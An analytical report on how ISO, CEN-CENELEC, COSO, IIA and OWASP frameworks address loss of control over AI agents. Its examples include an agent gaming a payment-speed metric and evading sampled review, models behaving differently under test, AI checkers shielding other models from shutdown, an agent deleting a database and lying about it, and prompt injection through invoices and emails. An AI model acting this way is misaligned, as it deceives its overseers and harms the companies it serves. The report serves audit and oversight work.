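ISO/IEC 42001 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on assessing risk. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as a set of techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks, aligned with ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it gives the auditor in the example no additional requirement to enforce.

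A third document is much closer to the scientific concern. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification for people who design and use AI systems. It uses "control" in the engineering sense of comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any difference, and explicitly distinguishes this from the organisational sense in ISO/IEC 23894.

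Controllability is the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". It has two conditions:

- The system can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

In TS 8200, a state is a stage of operation, such as "moving" or "stopped" for a delivery robot. In an "out of control state", a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". This is the standard's nearest equivalent to "loss of control", a phrase it uses to define a safe state but leaves undefined.

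The TS 8200 definition does not explicitly assume a cooperative system, since one that rejected every instruction would fail the second condition and count as uncontrollable. However, the definition covers only what a system is able to do. A model that obeyed instructions during testing and ignored them later would still have shown that it "can" execute them. The first condition has a similar problem, because a system able to report its state accurately may still report it falsely.

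The listed causes of an out-of-control state, "system defection", communication interruption, resource limitation and security, also suggest breakdown more than resistance. "Defection" could mean that a system turns against its operators, but it more likely means a defect because it appears alongside lost connections and resource shortages. The list is open-ended, so resistance could still count as a cause. The definition is better suited to a machine that might fail to respond than to one that might conceal what it is doing.

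TS 8200 nevertheless contains an idea that would help with a system that resists control. It treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI function and one that makes it controllable. An off switch in the second system need not depend on the model's cooperation, but it works only if the model cannot interfere with it. Designers cannot take that for granted, because models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. The controller can also be "another external agent" instead of a human, which could be a weakness if that agent is an AI model that protects other models from shutdown.

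The specification also defines the "cost of control", which includes the resources spent and any side effects. Engineers could use this to describe cases where people can regain control only at enormous expense. An organisation seeking a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to use any of these concepts. The standard's guidance in Annex B only lists "usability and controllability" among the things to consider when designing a system.

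### The European standards

The European Union needed standards that began with harm to people, because its AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. (A separate Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models.) The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as a way to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, through their joint committee, JTC 21. According to the Council of the European Union's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025), organisations that follow these standards may presume their systems meet the Act's requirements.

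ISO/IEC 42001 was not suitable for this purpose. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, pointed out in a webinar that existing standards do not match that article. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not cover a strategy for complying with the Act. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard from 2026, but the legal presumption applies only once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal as supporting the Act.

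The draft that matters most for loss of control is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228. It applies to risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights" and is explicitly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This reverses the starting point of ISO/IEC 42001:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | "effect of uncertainty", good or bad | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
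| Starting point | The organisation's AI objectives | Hazards to people's health, safety and rights |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation sets criteria | The provider sets objective criteria |
| Main user | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |

Loss of control could count as a hazard under the draft, because a system that people could not stop might injure them or interfere with their rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure also counts when it can lead to such harm, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces the draft's opening clauses. The draft has sections on identifying hazards and testing systems, including under real-world conditions. A provider using the draft would find it harder to claim that harm to the public was outside its assessment.

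Providers would still have considerable freedom. The draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk, and it directs providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when judging whether a system is suitable for sale. A note says this does not necessarily include scientific research "still in an experimental stage". A provider could argue that it need not test for deception or resistance to shutdown because such tests are still experimental. The effect could resemble that of NIST's evidence rule, although the note concerns what counts as good practice and does not exclude any hazard.

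The standards were late. CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if members approved it at the enquiry stage, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. The two organisations called this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

The EU also gave companies more time to meet the high-risk obligations. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals list the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

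By December 2026, a provider could organise its quality management under a finished European standard, but the risk management standard, which covers identifying hazards, was still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard in July as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The risk management draft went out for enquiry in May. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Germany's public consultation on it ran until 11 November, and iTeh Standards gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027.

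### Arguments for and against process standards

Process standards can outlast particular technologies. Unlike NIST's generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 42001 needed no extension to cover agents, because it requires organisations to repeat their risk assessments when significant changes occur. The standard also fits any organisation. The sectors it gives as examples include health, defence, finance and energy, and no single list of hazards would suit them all. A long list could also lead organisations to stop looking for other hazards once they had ticked every item.

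Some of the process would be useful even for a risk the organisation had overlooked. Annex A includes a channel for reporting concerns about AI systems, and the accompanying guidance calls for protection from reprisals. An engineer who noticed an agent evading its restrictions could report it there even if the risk assessment hadn't mentioned that possibility.

One objection is that an organisation can complete the process without carrying out a meaningful test. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that frameworks including ISO/IEC 42001 require organisations to assess risks but give them little help in measuring the risks they name. They cite published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from its context. It revealed none when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but the rate rose to 51% with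 one example and 84% with three. A company could run only the easiest version of a leak test, document it and report a perfect score. All three work for a company that sells AI audits, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the figures come from a public benchmark.

For loss of control, the difficulty starts earlier, because the organisation may never name the risk. A general standard can require organisations to consider a specific issue. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 already requires every organisation to "determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". The organisation can decide that it is not, but it has to consider the question. ISO could add a similar sentence about whether people can reliably stop the organisation's AI systems. This would apply just as widely and would give the auditor in the example a clause to cite.

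## How auditors recast autonomous AI as an internal control problem

When companies began to use AI agents, auditors already had a general internal control method for helping organisations meet their objectives. The method came from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private US initiative founded in 1985. In February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying it to generative AI. The guidance identifies specific risks and safeguards, including some for agents, whereas an organisation can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without naming any particular hazard.

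### Internal control

COSO's framework, last revised in 2013, defines internal control as a process that gives an organisation reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. These concern operations (working effectively and efficiently), reporting (producing reliable accounts and other reports) and compliance (obeying laws and regulations). For example, a rule that two people must approve every large payment serves all three, because it makes theft harder, keeps false payments out of the accounts and helps the company meet its legal duties.

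The framework has five components, which contain 17 principles:

- Control environment (principles 1 to 5): ethical values, board oversight, clear responsibilities, competent staff and accountability.
- Risk assessment (6 to 9): suitable objectives, analysis of risks, fraud, and significant changes.
- Control activities (10 to 12): the safeguards themselves, general controls over technology, and the policies that put them into practice.
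- Information and communication (13 to 15): good information, shared inside and outside the organisation.
- Monitoring activities (16 and 17): checks that the controls work, and reports on those that do not.

A risk belongs in this framework if it threatens one of the organisation's objectives. Harm to outsiders therefore counts when it breaks a law, loses the organisation money, damages its reputation, or conflicts with an objective the organisation has set itself.

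### The 2026 guidance

In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) keep all five components and 17 principles of COSO's internal control framework. They argue that generative AI leaves COSO's foundation unchanged but "changes the terrain on which the foundation is built". COSO released the publication on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

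All five authors work in accounting, auditing or finance. Three are academics, Jason Guthrie is a managing director at the audit firm EY, and Jason Pikoos is a finance director at Meta, which builds large AI models. COSO's sponsors are five US-based professional bodies, none of which specialises in AI: the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of CPAs, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). According to *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), the intended readers include managers, financial controllers, security leaders, internal and external auditors, and board committees.

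COSO had already published on AI. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from the state accountants' society TSCPA, describes a 2021 paper by three Deloitte authors that applied COSO's other framework, on enterprise risk management, to AI. COSO also had guidance on robotic process automation, in which software follows fixed rules to copy what a clerk does on a screen. Emett and colleagues explain that generative AI needs something more because its output is probabilistic and can sound certain when it is wrong, its models and prompts change often, it can multiply small errors, and almost anyone can start using it. They conclude that an organisation should treat each output as a claim that needs evidence.

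They describe seven groups of risk:

- data quality, source and completeness;
- reliability and consistency;
- explainability and transparency;
- security and privacy;
- bias and fairness;
- third-party and vendor risk;
- governance and accountability.

They do not include loss of control or a system that pursues the wrong goal. The word "misalignment" occurs once, in "threshold misalignment", which refers to automatic processing with a cut-off set at the wrong level. Emett and colleagues include agents in their definition of generative AI, as models that plan and adapt tasks "to achieve a defined goal". This wording assumes that the agent pursues the goal somebody defined.

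The entry on bias supports Michael Power's prediction that organisations recast harm to the public as harm to themselves. Emett and colleagues say that bias can create "legal, regulatory, or reputational exposure" and lead to poor decisions that reduce revenue or raise costs. They do not mention the people a biased system treats unfairly in this entry, although elsewhere they want acceptable-use policies to limit uses that may be unfair.

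### Autonomous task execution

Emett and colleagues sort uses of generative AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly. Their eight capability types are data extraction, data transformation, transaction processing, workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, forecasting and judgment, monitoring, summarising, and collaboration with people. Appendix B profiles each type, with its risks, controls for every COSO component, metrics and the documents an auditor could ask to see.

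The fourth type, workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, is the closest to the scientific concern. In it, AI agents "coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with minimal human input". Its profile contains the following:

| Part of the profile | Contents |
|---|---|
| Risks | Routing rules that break segregation of duties; policy misapplied through faulty logic; unapproved changes to routing; unclear reasons for giving some tasks priority |
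| Control environment | A steward for AI-driven workflows; approval requirements for changes to them |
| Risk assessment | Scenario tests of unusual cases; a search for conflicts of duties that AI decisions create |
| Control activities | Simulation of routing changes before they go live; approval of changes by several people; visible reasons for routing decisions |
| Information and communication | Notice of changes in routing logic; a channel for disputes |
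| Monitoring | Audits of routing outcomes; analysis of overrides and escalations |
| Metrics | Share of automatically approved transactions that are within the rules; override and escalation rates; number of conflicts of duties |
| Evidence | Routing rulebook, simulation results, change approvals, notices to users |

Segregation of duties, one of the oldest controls against fraud, means that no one person can both carry out and approve the same transaction. Applying it to agents makes sense, but the profile covers much less than the definition. Nearly everything in it concerns routing, or who gets which task. In the worked example, an internal audit team's system sent a project to a junior staff member because of a wrong tag. The profile has no control for restricting which tools an agent may use or for switching it off.

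The type's title also changes, from "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution" in the main text to "workflow orchestration and dynamic process management" in Appendix B. The second title may be left over from an earlier draft, because the appendix also gives the profile on human-AI collaboration the wrong title. The controls fit the second title better, since they would suit a system that passes work between people but barely cover one that does the work itself.

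The main text also covers agents under the principle on fraud. Emett and colleagues warn that agents bring "authorization risks, excessive agency, and insecure interfaces", and they ask organisations to work out how insiders or outsiders could exploit these weaknesses. They treat an agent with too much freedom as dangerous because a dishonest person might use it. NIST's list similarly deals with attackers more readily than with the model's own conduct.

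### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with purchase orders and delivery records, sends doubtful ones to staff and pays the rest. It combines three of the capability types (data extraction, transaction processing and autonomous task execution), and the company adopts every control in all three profiles.

These controls would deal well with many failures:

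- The agent misreads the discount on a new style of invoice. Two people review each new template before the company relies on it, and invoices that the agent reads with low confidence go to a person.
- A routing rule sends an invoice for approval to the employee who ordered the goods. The search for conflicts of duties finds the rule.
- An employee raises the limit for automatic payment to let false invoices through. The change needs approval from several people and leaves a record.
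- The model's developer releases an update that makes matching less accurate. The company reviews the system's stability after the change and can return to the earlier configuration.

Prompt injection is harder to deal with. For example, an attacker might hide text in an invoice to make the agent change a supplier's bank details. Emett and colleagues name this risk and recommend anomaly alerts and checks on the format of incoming data. An unusual bank account might set off an alert, but a well-made fake could pass.

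Suppose the company judges the agent partly by how quickly it clears doubtful invoices, a transaction-processing metric. The agent finds that large invoices wait days for approval and, without being told to, starts splitting them into payments below the approval limit. Each payment follows the rules, so the share of automatic approvals that comply stays at 100%. Escalations also fall, which looks like an improvement.

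An experienced auditor might still catch the agent, because employees have long split payments in the same way. Adding up payments by supplier and comparing the totals with the original invoices will reveal the pattern. COSO's method can therefore detect misaligned behaviour without a concept of misalignment. It is less helpful for finding the cause. Emett and colleagues want investigators to consider configuration errors, retrieval problems, prompt design, poor data, and changes to the model or by the vendor. A company working from that list would probably add a line to the prompt forbidding split payments but keep the speed measure that encouraged them.

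### An agent that behaves differently when someone checks it

COSO's controls test an agent before and after it starts real work. The earlier tests are weaker here because a model may perform differently when the result affects its deployment, as the capability tests in Bengio and colleagues' report showed. An agent that could recognise a simulation might process every test invoice correctly and then split real ones.

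Checks on completed payments are stronger, because the agent has already acted and the bank has its own record. If the agent mishandles 1% of payments and an auditor examines 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a sample of 60, it is about 45%. The odds are the same whether the agent is honest, careless or deceptive.

They do depend on the agent being unable to predict or influence the sample. Emett and colleagues allow human review to range from repeating all of the AI system's work to "risk-based sampling of exceptions". An exception is usually a case where the system reports low confidence. If the company reviews only those, the agent's confidence score determines which payments a person sees. An agent that reported high confidence in its split payments would then escape review, however large the sample.

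In Emett and colleagues' main example of autonomous task execution, the agent pulls the accounting data, runs the reconciliations, escalates exceptions and compiles the responses into a package for a person to review. That person may be checking little more than the agent's account of its own work. However, the paper sets a higher standard of evidence for financial reporting when managers rely on AI output without repeating the work. Managers must document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how they chose the sample, and keep enough evidence to support the control. These records show which system was running, but not whether it behaved the same way when no one was monitoring it.

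Auditors can apply a familiar remedy by drawing a random sample from the bank's records and keeping activity logs where the agent cannot edit them. COSO's search for conflicts of duties could support this remedy if an auditor counted it as a conflict when the same agent makes payments and prepares the evidence about them. Emett and colleagues do not make this connection.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

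Emett and colleagues include "GenAI can help govern GenAI" among the five characteristics on which organisations should base their controls. Their main example is multi-model validation, in which a company compares the outputs of independent models to find inconsistency, bias or drift.

The efficiency argument for using a second model to check the agent's work is strong. If the accounts-payable agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and a person needs five minutes to repeat each match, checking all of them would take 833 hours, or about five full-time staff, which would cancel much of the saving from the agent. A second model could check every invoice overnight, whereas people would have time to check only a sample. Emett and colleagues say that AI makes possible some monitoring that would "otherwise be impractical at scale", and they are probably right about routine mistakes.

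A model that checks another by comparing their answers will miss any mistake they both make. Suppose the agent gets 200 of the 10,000 invoices wrong, and the checker catches 95% of the errors that don't come from a fault the two models share. If they share no faults, 10 errors get through. If 80 of the errors come from a shared fault, the checker misses those 80 and 6 of the other 120, so 86 get through. The company would see 114 corrections and might take them as proof that the check worked.

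Shared faults are likely when both models come from the same developer, learned from similar data or read the same doctored invoice. Emett and colleagues specify "independent" models but don't say how to test for independence. Buying from two vendors would not be enough if both products ran on the same underlying model. A company could extend the performance tests that Emett and colleagues also recommend by planting known errors among its invoices and checking whether the two systems miss the same ones.

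An AI checker might also fail to report what it finds, like the models in the University of California experiments that protected other models from shutdown. If that happened in a finance department, adding more AI reviewers would increase the number of approvals without adding much assurance.

Emett and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that monitoring systems "ironically" need monitoring too. They recommend regular recalibration, approval by two people for changes to the detection logic, and reviews of closed cases. They also allow a company to compare a model with a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. This is the better check for supplier payments, because a short program can test whether an invoice, a purchase order and a delivery record show the same quantity and price, and hidden instructions in a document can't change how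 it applies that test. No equally simple program can check a sales forecast or a legal summary, so the case for AI checkers is strongest for outputs like these, which are the hardest to verify by other means.

### The IIA's framework and ISACA's definition

The IIA, a COSO sponsor with more than 245,000 members, has its own guidance on AI. Its *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese edition of its AI Auditing Framework, updates a 2017 version and covers three domains, which are board governance, management and internal audit. COSO's guidance suggests safeguards for a particular use of AI, whereas the IIA's checklist mostly covers the organisation around it. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has an AI strategy, a responsible executive, a list of its AI uses, a policy on acceptable use, staff training and regular reports to the board.

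Neither document names loss of control. The IIA's nearest equivalent is a passage on "self-aware" AI, the last of four types in a classification from IBM. The IIA connects this type with artificial general intelligence, describes it as having something like a rich inner consciousness, and calls it theoretical. The definitions of loss of control that scientists and officials use do not require consciousness, and an agent that disables its own monitoring is a problem without it. But an auditor who learned about the subject from the IIA's passage could reasonably put it aside.

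The IIA's list of AI risks covers biased results, privacy, accountability, transparency, explanation, financial harm or inequality, environmental damage, disinformation and copyright. The IIA cites a Forbes article by the business writer Bernard Marr for the list. The version on his own website, *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence* (Marr, 2023), has "Existential Risks" as its fifteenth item, on systems that "may not be aligned with human values or priorities". It also mentions a possible loss of human control, in connection with autonomous weapons. The IIA's list includes neither. The IIA gives no reason for these omissions, and it also left out the arms race, concentration of power and job losses. Its list does include environmental damage, which has no entry in Marr's article. Judging only from the two lists, the IIA seems to have kept the risks an auditor could connect with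 a company's policies.

The IIA's list includes harm to outsiders, such as unfair treatment of parts of the population, so it fits Power's prediction less well than COSO's entry on bias does. The IIA's glossary fits the prediction better than its list, because it defines a risk as something that threatens the achievement of an objective.

The IIA warns that internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance about AI because it is so complex and changes so fast, and it accepts that they may never fully understand how a system works inside. It advises them to concentrate on whether the input data are accurate and how someone reviews the results. When a vendor will not explain its training data, the auditor should record the gap, tell the board about the possible effects and suggest ways to reduce them, possibly by changing vendor. In its English summary, however, The IIA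 (2024) says that the framework emphasises "reasonable assurance", which in auditing is normally a higher level than limited assurance. A board that read only the summary could expect more than the framework promises.

ISACA, the professional association for information technology auditors, publishes COBIT, a control framework that the IIA mentions beside COSO's. The IIA's glossary also takes its definition of AI from ISACA's 2022 glossary, which calls it an advanced computer system that can simulate human abilities, such as analysis, by following a predetermined set of rules. This describes older automation better than it describes a language model. If a system only follows rules written in advance, its failures must come from bad rules or bad data, and it cannot acquire a goal that nobody intended. COSO's 2026 guidance contradicts this, listing as the first characteristic of generative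 AI that it is "probabilistic, not deterministic". ISACA's definition predates the release of most current AI products, so it is weak evidence of how ISACA's members work today, but the IIA was still using it in 2024.

### How auditors rank AI risk and how much of it they audit

Auditors rank AI high among their organisations' risks but say they do not audit it enough. The most detailed global figures come from the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 Risk in Focus*, which surveyed 4,073 audit leaders in 131 countries and territories between April and June 2025. On average across the regions, 48% placed digital disruption, a category that includes AI, among their organisation's five biggest risks, up from 39% a year earlier. Only 32% placed it among the five areas that took the most audit time, up 7 percentage points. The foundation reports that one of the biggest obstacles is getting people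 with the skills to assess such fast-changing technology.

A newer survey covers 797 chief audit executives and senior auditors in Europe and the UK. The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27 Interim Report* ranks 16 risks by seven measures. The table gives six of them for AI, with cybersecurity and financial risk for comparison:

| | Digital disruption and AI | Cybersecurity | Financial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
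| Importance of the risk | 2nd | 1st | 8th |
| Severity | 2nd | 1st | 11th |
| Maturity of risk management | 16th | 2nd | 1st |
| Audit effort | 8th | 1st | 5th |
| Adequacy of audit coverage | 12th | 3rd | 1st |
| Plans to increase coverage | 1st | 2nd | 10th |

Financial risk has the best coverage although auditors consider it only moderately important, which suggests that habit and regulation, as well as risk, shape audit plans. By contrast, auditors rank AI second for severity and last for maturity, meaning they think their organisations manage it less well than any other risk on the list. AI is also the area where they most often intend to increase coverage.

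Other surveys had similar results. The IIA's *Risk in Focus* for 2026/2027, based on more than 3,000 responses worldwide, found that the fastest-changing risks have some of the weakest governance and lowest audit coverage. The IIA (2026) reported in February that only four in ten of the more than 370 senior audit leaders it surveyed in North America thought their teams were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI.

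None of these surveys measures concern about loss of control. "Digital disruption" is a broad category, and the Internal Audit Foundation says its meaning varies by region. In Africa it often means moving from paper to digital processes, while in Asia Pacific it has more to do with fear that competitors will adopt new technology first. An auditor could rank it second without thinking about an agent that resists correction. The figures do show that auditors are already behind on ordinary uses of AI, which leaves them little spare capacity for loss of control.

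### The auditors' defence

Internal auditors can reasonably defend this focus on internal control, though critics could call it too narrow for a risk that might affect the whole of society. Their mandate covers one organisation's objectives, and they have no authority over other companies and no special knowledge of what society should accept. Governments can set rules to protect the public, and auditors then consider those rules under the compliance objective.

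Auditors can also point out that they must be able to test a control. They can check whether two people approved a change, but not whether a model "has good values". Signing off on a safeguard that nobody could test would give the board false comfort, which is arguably worse than none. David Wood, who co-wrote COSO's guidance, defended using established principles on practical grounds. Lamb quotes him as saying that organisations can then build systems that are "both adaptable and audit ready".

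The argument from mandate explains why an auditor at a furniture company shouldn't estimate the chance of human extinction, but not why the profile for autonomous agents has no control for stopping one. Being able to stop an agent serves all three of COSO's objectives, because an agent that keeps paying the wrong suppliers creates problems for operations, reporting and quite possibly compliance.

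Auditors could also test whether people can stop an agent, so difficulty of testing is not a good reason to leave this out. An auditor could arrange for someone to withdraw the accounts-payable agent's access on an ordinary working day, time how long payments took to stop, and check the bank's records for any that went out afterwards. The Chartered IIA already recommends broadly similar work. It observes that disruption and uncertainty are harder to "audit with a checklist" and encourages auditors to test decision-making, resilience and preparedness, including through scenario analysis and stress tests. A shutdown drill would show whether people could stop the agent that day, but it would be less reliable for a system that could recognise the drill and cooperate until it was over.

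## How security bodies recast it as excess permissions and rogue agents

Security engineers plan for attackers more than auditors do. Much of their guidance on AI comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose contributors publish "Top 10" lists of software risks. Two entries in these lists come close to describing loss of control. "Excessive Agency" covers companies letting an AI system do more than its job requires, and "Rogue Agents" covers systems that stop acting as intended.

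### Excessive agency

OWASP ranked Excessive Agency eighth in its first list for applications built on language models, which dates from 2023. The entry rose to sixth in the 2025 list and third in the 2026 list. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, it is the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. It usually has one or more of three root causes:

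- excessive functionality, when the system has tools it does not need;
- excessive permissions, when its tools have more access than the task requires;
- excessive autonomy, when nobody has to approve its high-impact actions.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails through an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it, and the assistant does so. The developer could have guarded against this by choosing an add-on that only reads mail, giving it read-only access to the mailbox, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

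OWASP's *LLM08*, the entry in the first list, used the same example and the same root causes, but some of the wording changed in 2025:

| | First list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that lead to damage | "unexpected/ambiguous" | "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" |
| Malicious sources | Prompt injection, malicious plugins | Also "a malicious/compromised peer agent" |
| What a human should approve | "all actions" | "high-impact actions" |

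The first two changes gave outside attackers more prominence. The third was probably made because nobody can approve every step of an agent that takes hundreds. But it means the company has to decide in advance which actions are high-impact, and an agent that splits a large payment into small ones could stay below the threshold.

Both versions of OWASP's entry apply "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP lists invented facts, badly written prompts and poor models among the causes, but not misalignment. The definition still covers a misaligned model, because a read-only login stops it from sending mail whatever its goal. The entry deals with opportunity, one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for severe scenarios.

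OWASP counts an agent's permissions as excessive if they go beyond what its job requires. The weakness of this test is that necessary permissions can also be dangerous. An agent that maintains servers may need administrator access, for example, and can do great damage with it. As companies give agents bigger jobs, more dangerous permissions will count as necessary.

For the 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explained that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. OWASP therefore does not treat a low number of recorded incidents as proof of a low risk. This reasoning would also support listing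 loss of control, though less strongly, because security teams have directly experienced prompt injection but not a complete loss of control.

### The list for agents

OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies with contributing, and the review board included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The entries are:

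1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker plants instructions that change what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses legitimate tools harmfully.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with authority it should not have.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, model or other component from outside is unsafe.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs harmful code.
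6. Memory and context poisoning: false information in the agent's memory affects its later work.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: one fault spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much.
10. Rogue agents.

Most of the first nine entries involve an attacker, although a cascading failure can begin with a simple mistake. An agent that causes trouble by itself fits most naturally under Rogue Agents, so how much of the 2023 warning the list retains depends on how it defines that entry.

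### Compromised, misaligned or both

OWASP's leaders have described rogue agents, the last entry on its list, in different ways. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides, the list's co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) includes a summary marked "Release Candidate" that defines them as "compromised or malicious agents" that "deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows". A later slide has "misaligned or compromised" instead. In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

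A compromised agent is one that an outsider has taken over or corrupted, so a company can prevent the problem by keeping outsiders out. A misaligned agent may misbehave without an outsider's involvement. "Malicious" could mean that a criminal built the agent or that the agent has harmful aims of its own.

Other readers have chosen different parts of this range. Auth0, which sells login software, mentions only compromised agents. The online lesson *Rogue agents*, from the security company Snyk, describes them as "malicious or compromised", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* uses "compromised or misaligned". Zealynx, another security firm, argues that rogue means "misaligned in production" and need not involve malice. Its examples include a customer-support agent that closes tickets after partial answers because its operator measures tickets resolved.

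PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* offers a way to reconcile these readings by focusing on how an agent behaves once it diverges, whatever the cause. On this reading, the entry covers both compromised and misaligned agents. It includes "goal drift and scheming", in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective.

OWASP's example also supports the broader reading. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then "hid it and lied about it", in words Sotiropoulos attributes to the company's chief executive. Sotiropoulos says the cause was a maintenance task that the agent had invented, with no attacker involved. OWASP's list therefore includes misalignment, as NIST's draft did. But Stix and colleagues' classification would count the example only as a deviation. Sotiropoulos plays down the more alarming interpretation in another slide, titled "'Deceptive' Behaviours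 not a Terminator Movie".

The broader reading still leaves out agents that had the wrong goal from the start, because "drift" and "deviate" both suggest an agent that began well and later changed. The coin-collecting agent in Bengio and colleagues' report is one example. A company that looks for changes in behaviour would record such an agent's first weeks as normal and compare all its later behaviour with them.

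### How researchers have used the entry

Later research shows how easily OWASP's entry on rogue agents can lose its connection with misalignment. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) matches safeguards for coding agents to OWASP's ten risks. It assigns none to rogue agents, which it puts out of scope on the grounds that they require "persistent undetected agent operation across an environment". However, the coding agent in OWASP's own example did its damage with one command.

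*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies 451 incidents under OWASP's headings, most of them under more than one. Its rule for rogue agents includes "adversary-operated agent use". If a criminal directs an agent to attack a company, the incident therefore falls under rogue agents. The agent is doing what its user wants, so a rise in the number of rogue-agent incidents would not show that misalignment had become more common.

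The investigation method in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) starts from the harm and traces data back to where malicious content entered. The method suits the two kinds of attack in the paper's threat model, which both bring in bad data from outside. If an agent instead had a badly chosen goal, an investigator using this method might find no entry point and be unable to identify the cause.

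These research papers have limited aims, and excluding a hard problem is often sensible. But *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes OWASP's lists more generally as difficult to turn into safeguards. When a heading is vague and has no obvious safeguard, security teams are likely to focus first on the attacks they already know how to stop.

### The remedies

The main remedy is least agency, which means giving an agent no more tools, access or freedom to act than its task needs. It extends the older security rule of least privilege, which covers only access. To limit excessive agency, OWASP recommends narrow tools over general ones. For instance, an agent that has to write a file should have a tool that only writes files, rather than one that can run any command.

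Scoped identity means an agent acts under an identity with limited rights. An agent working for one employee should be able to reach only that employee's documents, and a departmental database should check its authority separately. OWASP advises developers to put this check in the database or other receiving system "rather than relying on an LLM to decide". This matters for loss of control because the restriction does not depend on the model's honesty or good judgement.

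Logging records what the agent did. OWASP groups it with rate limits on actions, as measures that can reduce damage but will not prevent excessive agency.

Finally, operators need to be able to stop an agent. Snyk recommends kill switches, quick withdrawal of the agent's credentials, and quarantine that preserves its memory and recent actions for investigators. A person then has to approve its return to service. COSO's profile for autonomous agents has nothing comparable.

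An automated system can act too fast for a stop procedure to work, even when no one is resisting it. Snyk cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update set off unintended trades. Stopping an agent can also get harder over time, because switching it off breaks more work as other agents and staff come to rely on its output. A company may keep the technical ability to stop an agent but find it too disruptive to use. Snyk therefore suggests keeping a record of who uses each agent's output.

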